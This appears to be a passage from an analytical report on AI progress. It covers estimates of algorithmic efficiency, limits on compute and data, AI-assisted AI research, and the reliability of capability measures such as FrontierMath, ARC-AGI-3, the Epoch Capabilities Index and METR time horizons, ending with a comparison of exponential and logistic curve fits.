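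The apparent agreement between several of the lower estimates is weak support for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions the match between three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first figure is for the compute needed for pre-training, the second is a guess by Amodei, and the third is for the falling price of running open models. The underlying quantities could easily change at different rates.

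### Whether the gains depend on scale

A rate of 10x a year would mean that methods became about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated a similar puzzle in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that an earlier paper had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

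Researchers trained small models with and without certain improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7x, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one, so some of the improvements must have overlapped. Even with generous estimates from other studies for tokenisers, data and other untested changes, the total was less than 100x.

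The rest of the gain seemed to depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. They were then replaced by the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage increased as models grew.

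Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a gain of 352x. Moving from Kaplan's proportions of model size and data to Chinchilla's gave 3.7x, and everything else they included gave 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. On a log scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20x.

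The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result depends on the curves keeping their slopes over another five orders of magnitude. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930x, about twice the revised figure. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether gains depend on scale, and assumed that they don't.

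If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Even if developers invented nothing new and only trained today's kind of Transformer with more compute every year, efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, though it wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Researchers using the LSTM baseline could therefore keep measuring rapid "algorithmic progress" after useful invention had stopped.

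Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms, but doubling T raises capability to 400. They also suggest a different reading of the historical evidence, in which developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, developers might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

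### Better data or better algorithms

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. However, he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han tested the idea by combining published training recipes with public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. Together, the newest recipe and newest text improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, well below the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

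These models were tiny, and Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre material too. Better recipes may matter more at large scale, because many were designed to prevent very large runs from failing. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve their selection only so far before they need new material.

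Data can also make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the small model's compute, so they attribute the whole reduction to better methods, even though it depended on the large model having already been trained.

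### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

Frontier models' scores on Ho and colleagues' capability measure rose by 0.55 a year. They estimate that better methods would have raised scores by about 0.3 a year even if compute had stayed the same, a little over half of the total. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be from about a fifth to nine tenths.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses another study to attribute 46% (range 31% to 71%) of the growth in time horizons to algorithms. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.50 a year (4.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency by 1.27, so the algorithmic share is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50). A higher estimate of algorithmic progress raises this share, so the 46% has the same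 weaknesses as the estimates above and isn't independent evidence that algorithms contributed about half.

If gains from algorithms depend on scale, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. The Transformer's several-hundredfold advantage required both its invention and enough compute to benefit from it. Most of the gain would disappear if either were missing, so an analyst could reasonably credit most of it to either one.

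### Whether the inputs can keep growing

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that the growth can continue until 2030. By then, the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest did when the report was written. The chips and buildings for one such model would cost around $200 billion, and the largest runs would need gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Epoch AI examines money, chips, power and data, and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop. The most credible causes of a change, in its view, are investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of AI research.

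The report's figures also allow an estimate of when chips could become a limit. A frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips while it is running. That capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. If runs don't get longer, a single run would need a quarter of all capacity after three to four years and all of it after five to seven. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* explains why longer runs would help only for a while.

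The leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once their share is large, their growth will depend on how fast the world produces chips. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

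*Slowdown After 2028* bases its case for a slowdown on cost. It estimates that the best training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same growth rate, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve for the same price, about 1.4-fold a year.

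One commenter estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year instead, arguing that chip factories would keep expanding and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. The post's author answered that removing the profit margins would be a one-time gain worth less than three years of progress at the slower rate. Spending hasn't levelled off so far, but the post didn't expect it to until around 2029.

Training text may run short at about the same time. According to the post, Meta and Alibaba trained recent models on 40 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion before filtering. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the post describes as possible in 2028 or 2029, would need about 400 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's proportions. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute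 but requires more text. The post estimates that a model of this kind, trained with the same number of operations, could need 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer could train on the same 100 trillion tokens fourteen times, but by Muennighoff's formula this would be worth less than training on 1,000 trillion different ones.

*AI in 2030* says that human-written text may run out by 2030, but predicts that developers will also use images, video and synthetic data. Reasoning training also lets them use compute to generate data, because models learn from their own successful attempts at problems. This should work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

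### What a slowdown would do

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln g years. That is 1.7 years at fourfold annual growth, 5.2 years at the commenter's rate of 1.56-fold, and 6.8 years at 1.4-fold. By the post's calculation, compute could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Capability also depends on algorithms, so the effect on AI progress could be much smaller. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in effective compute would take under different assumptions.

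| Algorithmic progress | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 1.4x a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 4.1 |
| 3x a year, whatever happens to compute | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 |
| 10x a year, whatever happens to compute | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.4 |
| 3x a year at first, slowing in step with compute | 0.9 years | 3.8 years | 4.1 |

In the last row, algorithmic gains come entirely from using existing methods at larger scale, so progress slows as much as compute does. If the gains don't depend on scale, better methods would make up for much of the lost compute. This is why the disagreement over small LSTMs matters for forecasts of the 2030s.

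Another commenter on the post expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers would need time to learn how to use their largest systems well, and they could still run new experiments on the compute they already had.

### AI's contribution to its own research

AI could speed up algorithmic research enough to offset slower growth in compute. If better algorithms would otherwise triple effective compute each year, doing two years' research in one would multiply it by nine. Even with compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow 12.6-fold, slightly more than the 12-fold growth from quadrupling compute and tripling algorithmic efficiency. This calculation again assumes that the gains from better algorithms don't depend on scale.

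Some evidence points to a speedup of about this size. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026. Most of AI's share comes from helping human researchers, because AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

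In Tadepalli's model, such a speedup can sustain itself without more compute or more researchers only if AI improves quickly enough in both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and if only the output per unit of compute grows, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace.

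Tadepalli finds that AI probably meets the first condition and is almost exactly at the threshold for the second. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year in logarithmic units and research staff by 0.86, so each doubling of effort has produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

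The largest uncertainty is again the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate based on falling prices, 1.17, would give 1.36 doublings, well above the threshold. Gundlach's estimate of the gains that don't depend on scale, 0.09, would give only 0.1 doublings.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and for large experiments. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would have little effect until developers had enough training compute to use it. Data could be another obstacle, since AI might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such limits would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Some data work may be unusually easy to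 automate. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that worked best.

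## The historical record of AI capabilities

AI progress over the same period looks very different depending on how researchers measure it. The table compares mid-2025 with September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model.

| Measure | Mid-2025 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics | about 5% | 97.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 167 |
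| METR's 50% time horizon | about 3 hours | about a working week |

The best systems went from solving almost none of the problems on the mathematics test to solving almost all of them. The index rose by 17 points, and the time horizon grew more than tenfold. Much of the difference between these results comes from their units, because a percentage can't pass 100 while a length of time can keep doubling. The people who run these measures also changed them during this period, which can make AI appear to have changed when only the test did.

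### Test scores and changes to the tests

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the early score may have been too low. But the corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the system had solved only about 9% of the others.

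ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the test setup can matter. Players have to work out the rules of its game-like environments, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Progress seems to have sped up when measured in percentage points, with scores rising 30 points in about four months and then 32 in six weeks. In log-odds, the scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, which is a gain of roughly one a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend.

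On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and remember. This harness used features designed by OpenAI, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Changing the harness added 6.4 to the log-odds, while all the new models since March had together added 5.8. Plotting 0.5% and 99.9% on the same curve would therefore make a gain that came largely from the harness look like an improvement in the models.

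### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once the best systems have almost filled it. The ECI avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here, s is the score as a fraction, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

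On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On a benchmark with a = 0.1, a 14-point rise adds 1.4 to the log-odds, the same yearly increase as on the imaginary test that went from 5% to 93% in four years. The index can therefore grow steadily while scores on the individual tests behind it surge.

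AI companies also calculate their own versions. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times. The estimate covers only Anthropic's models, so the best score across all companies could still have grown more steadily.

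Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to anything outside them, but that this makes the result harder to interpret. For example, a person can't tell from a score of 167 what a model can do at work.

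### How METR measures a time horizon

METR ties capability to human working time, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The January 2026 version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR calculates a time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task while METR times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of two and eight hours would give four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times and uses an expert's figure instead.
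2. The AI system receives the same instructions and attempts the task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

   ln (p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

4. METR reports h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is one half.

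The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit doesn't use systems' release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth over time.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since the people METR times don't know the project. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

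A system with a two-hour time horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its time horizon, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Values and doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of the longest tasks that several leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks took a programmer. The estimates were about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

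The rate of this growth depends heavily on the period. The table shows the doubling times METR (2026) calculated when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Over two years, the slowest of the new growth rates would multiply the time horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300. The start date affects these rates more than the choice of tasks does.

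The choice of tasks also affects measured growth. With the new collection of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make growth look faster, although the models hadn't changed. Even so, the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023.

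In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method that had exaggerated the growth in time horizons. Its fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models' curves therefore crossed the 50% line too late, which made their time horizons too long, while weak models' time horizons tended to be too short. The correction reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions.

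METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Barry commented that this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year.

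### Too few long tasks

To find where a system's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that the best systems failed. None of its 228 tasks took people more than 30 hours, and only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31.

The 95% interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate, for example, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

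A few tasks can change a time horizon estimate a lot. When METR left out tasks whose instructions and solutions were public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from removing a small group of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise in the estimate.

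A system's time horizon can fall when it does better on the tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so removing them made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this might reduce the best systems' 50% time horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

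These errors matter less for a long trend than for a single model. Other reasonable curves would reduce recent time horizons by up to 35%, which is 0.6 of a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Since GPT-3.5, the time horizon had grown more than a thousandfold, or over ten doublings. An error of 0.6 doublings can't explain that growth, but it can easily make six months of progress look like a surge or a stall. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly criticizes the substantial overlap between METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months later, in June 2024, and which it considers obviously more capable.

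### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon. It follows from the same curve:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the 80% time horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% figure, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The same curve would put the 99% time horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks.

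METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates. A tenfold gap between them is 3.3 doublings. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, doubling every four months, systems would complete tasks of a given length at 80% reliability about 13 months after doing so at 50%.

The delay is uncertain because the 80% time horizon depends more on the choice of fitted curve than the 50% time horizon does. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent models' 50% time horizons but can double their 80% time horizons. For Opus 4.6, that would cut the delay from 13 months to nine or less.

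### Equal multiplications, unequal gains

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a curve that can rise faster at some lengths than at others, and fitted one curve for all the AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

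A system's time horizon could therefore rise from a few minutes to nearly half an hour with only a small improvement in ability, whereas the next tenfold increase required a much larger improvement. GPT-4 and other models of its era had time horizons in or near the flat range, and the estimates for these models changed the most. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. The models did better than METR's approach on all twelve measures of accuracy. The advantage was clear only when they pooled results across systems. For most individual systems, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

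They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on software tasks, even where it is a poor record of task lengths.

The finding makes long extrapolations riskier. Nobody knows how the difficulty of tasks rises with their length beyond about 30 hours. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could quadruple the time horizon. If they are much harder, the time horizon could grow more slowly even though systems keep improving at the same rate.

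Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Without such units, he thinks, people can't establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This is a strong objection to claims about general capability, but an employer who wants to know when a system will complete week-long software tasks doesn't need every doubling to be an equal gain.

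### Compute and the scores of released models

Training experiments hold most things constant, but released models differ in their data, methods and post-training. Researchers have therefore also studied how well compute predicts the scores of released models.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) examined models spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Its forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute had a mean error of 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in scores. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those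 abilities.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of about 7,000 models. Many of these were different post-trained versions of the same pre-trained model. They had the same pre-training compute, but their scores varied widely. The researchers therefore estimated how well the best models perform with a given amount of compute, instead of the average model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of models should fall below.

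At 10²⁴ operations, this boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on difficult science questions. To test whether the boundaries held over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the boundary, so the same compute was producing better results over time.

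Accounting for compute improved forecasts only modestly. Using one fixed boundary for each benchmark, regardless of compute, would have produced an error only about a quarter larger than the S-curve's. Before post-training, models with more compute sometimes scored lower than models with less. The upper limit rose more consistently with compute than individual scores did, so compute better predicts what developers could achieve with a model than how a particular model will perform.

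This is also a fairly easy test of stability. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. The results don't show whether the boundaries would hold for a model with ten times as much compute as any in the collection.

### Uneven progress

Epoch AI found faster progress in recent years on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It found no such speedup on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test whose format developers haven't focused on, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

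METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes a person isn't always a useful measure, though. Nguyen and Fithian note that in METR's data on understanding videos, this time had little to do with whether AI succeeded.

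Even within AI research, agents' success depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

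METR's time horizon for GPT-6 Astra is around a working week, which is surprising given that agents completed only 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. A rough fit of METR's formula to OpenAI's four figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or around a twentieth of a working week. That increase implies a doubling time of about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's update. The calculation uses only two ranges of task length, and employees may have given agents different work as the agents improved.

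In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is the main reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's chart. He says that real work is much messier, and that the 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Part of the gap comes from METR's tasks, which it describes as self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole. The two organisations also time different people. A task that takes a newcomer a week might take an OpenAI researcher a day, so a week on METR's scale could be much less on OpenAI's. Naam is right that an employer can't use the chart to decide how much work to delegate, but this doesn't make METR's measurements of its own tasks wrong.

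### Why the record can't isolate the effect of compute

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how much of the progress came from compute, because data and methods improved during the same years. The public record can also lag behind what companies already have, because they choose which models to release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released by early November.

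Ho and colleagues' formula for separating compute from better methods shows the problem. If everything except compute improves steadily with time, t, and C now stands for compute, the formula becomes

ECI = constant + u × ln C + v × t

If compute grows fivefold a year, ln C rises by 1.61 a year, so the index rises by 1.61 × u + v. The observed rise of 14 points fits u = 8.7 and v = 0, which would mean that compute accounted for the whole rise. But u = 0 and v = 14 fits equally well, as does any mixture of the two.

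All of these give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year. With growth of only 1.4-fold a year, the index would rise by about 3 points a year if compute had caused all of its past rise, and by 14 if compute had caused none of it. Most of this range is consistent with Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models within each generation, which holds the methods constant.

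## Exponential or S-curve: fitting different curves to the same record

A forecaster can also ignore compute and extend the record of capabilities over time. The forecast then depends on the choice of curve. If one person fits an exponential curve and another fits a logistic curve to the same measurements, they may expect very different futures for AI.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve follows the rule

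growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current value, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is a small fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, whatever the ceiling is. As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, early measurements therefore contain a lot of information about k and very little about L.

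Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every period. The table shows its length in minutes with a ceiling of 4 hours, a ceiling of 40 hours and no ceiling.

| Period | Ceiling of 240 minutes | Ceiling of 2,400 minutes | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 51 | 62 | 64 |
| 8 | 124 | 231 | 256 |
| 10 | 195 | 718 | 1,024 |
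| 12 | 227 | 1,514 | 4,096 |

One ceiling is ten times the other, but in period 6 the two curves differ by less than a quarter. By period 8 the lower curve has just passed its inflection point, and they still differ by less than a factor of two. METR (2026) puts the usual error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster with data right up to the inflection point could easily miss it.

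Other S-curves are even harder to identify. Sandberg and colleagues describe one that is perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even with unlimited, error-free measurements from before that point, a forecaster could not tell its ceiling from any higher one. They also simulated two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

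People who fit an S-curve too early tend to mistakenly place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the latest value. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study from July 2020 that predicted Covid-19 would peak that October, with 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasts of peak oil have a similar record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US production would peak around 1970, but he expected global production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising.

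Their main remedy is to learn something about the process from outside the data, such as that an epidemic can't infect more people than there are. They tested this by estimating a curve's ceiling, whose true value was 1, from five noisy early points, and repeated the test 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so their average estimate before seeing any data was already 1.

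### A logistic curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's record supports a plateau about as well as it supports continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared in February 2026. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

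Ge and colleagues compared several curves by averaging the squared errors across models. They don't state the unit of time, but it must be minutes, since no model in their data had a time horizon as long as three hours. The square root of that average gives a typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
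| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve is the only one in the table fitted by minimising squared error in minutes, which gives it an advantage in a comparison it seems to win easily. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight for every model. In squared minutes, a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with its time horizon of 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as one on GPT-4, with 5.4 minutes, so the newest models determine almost the whole fit.

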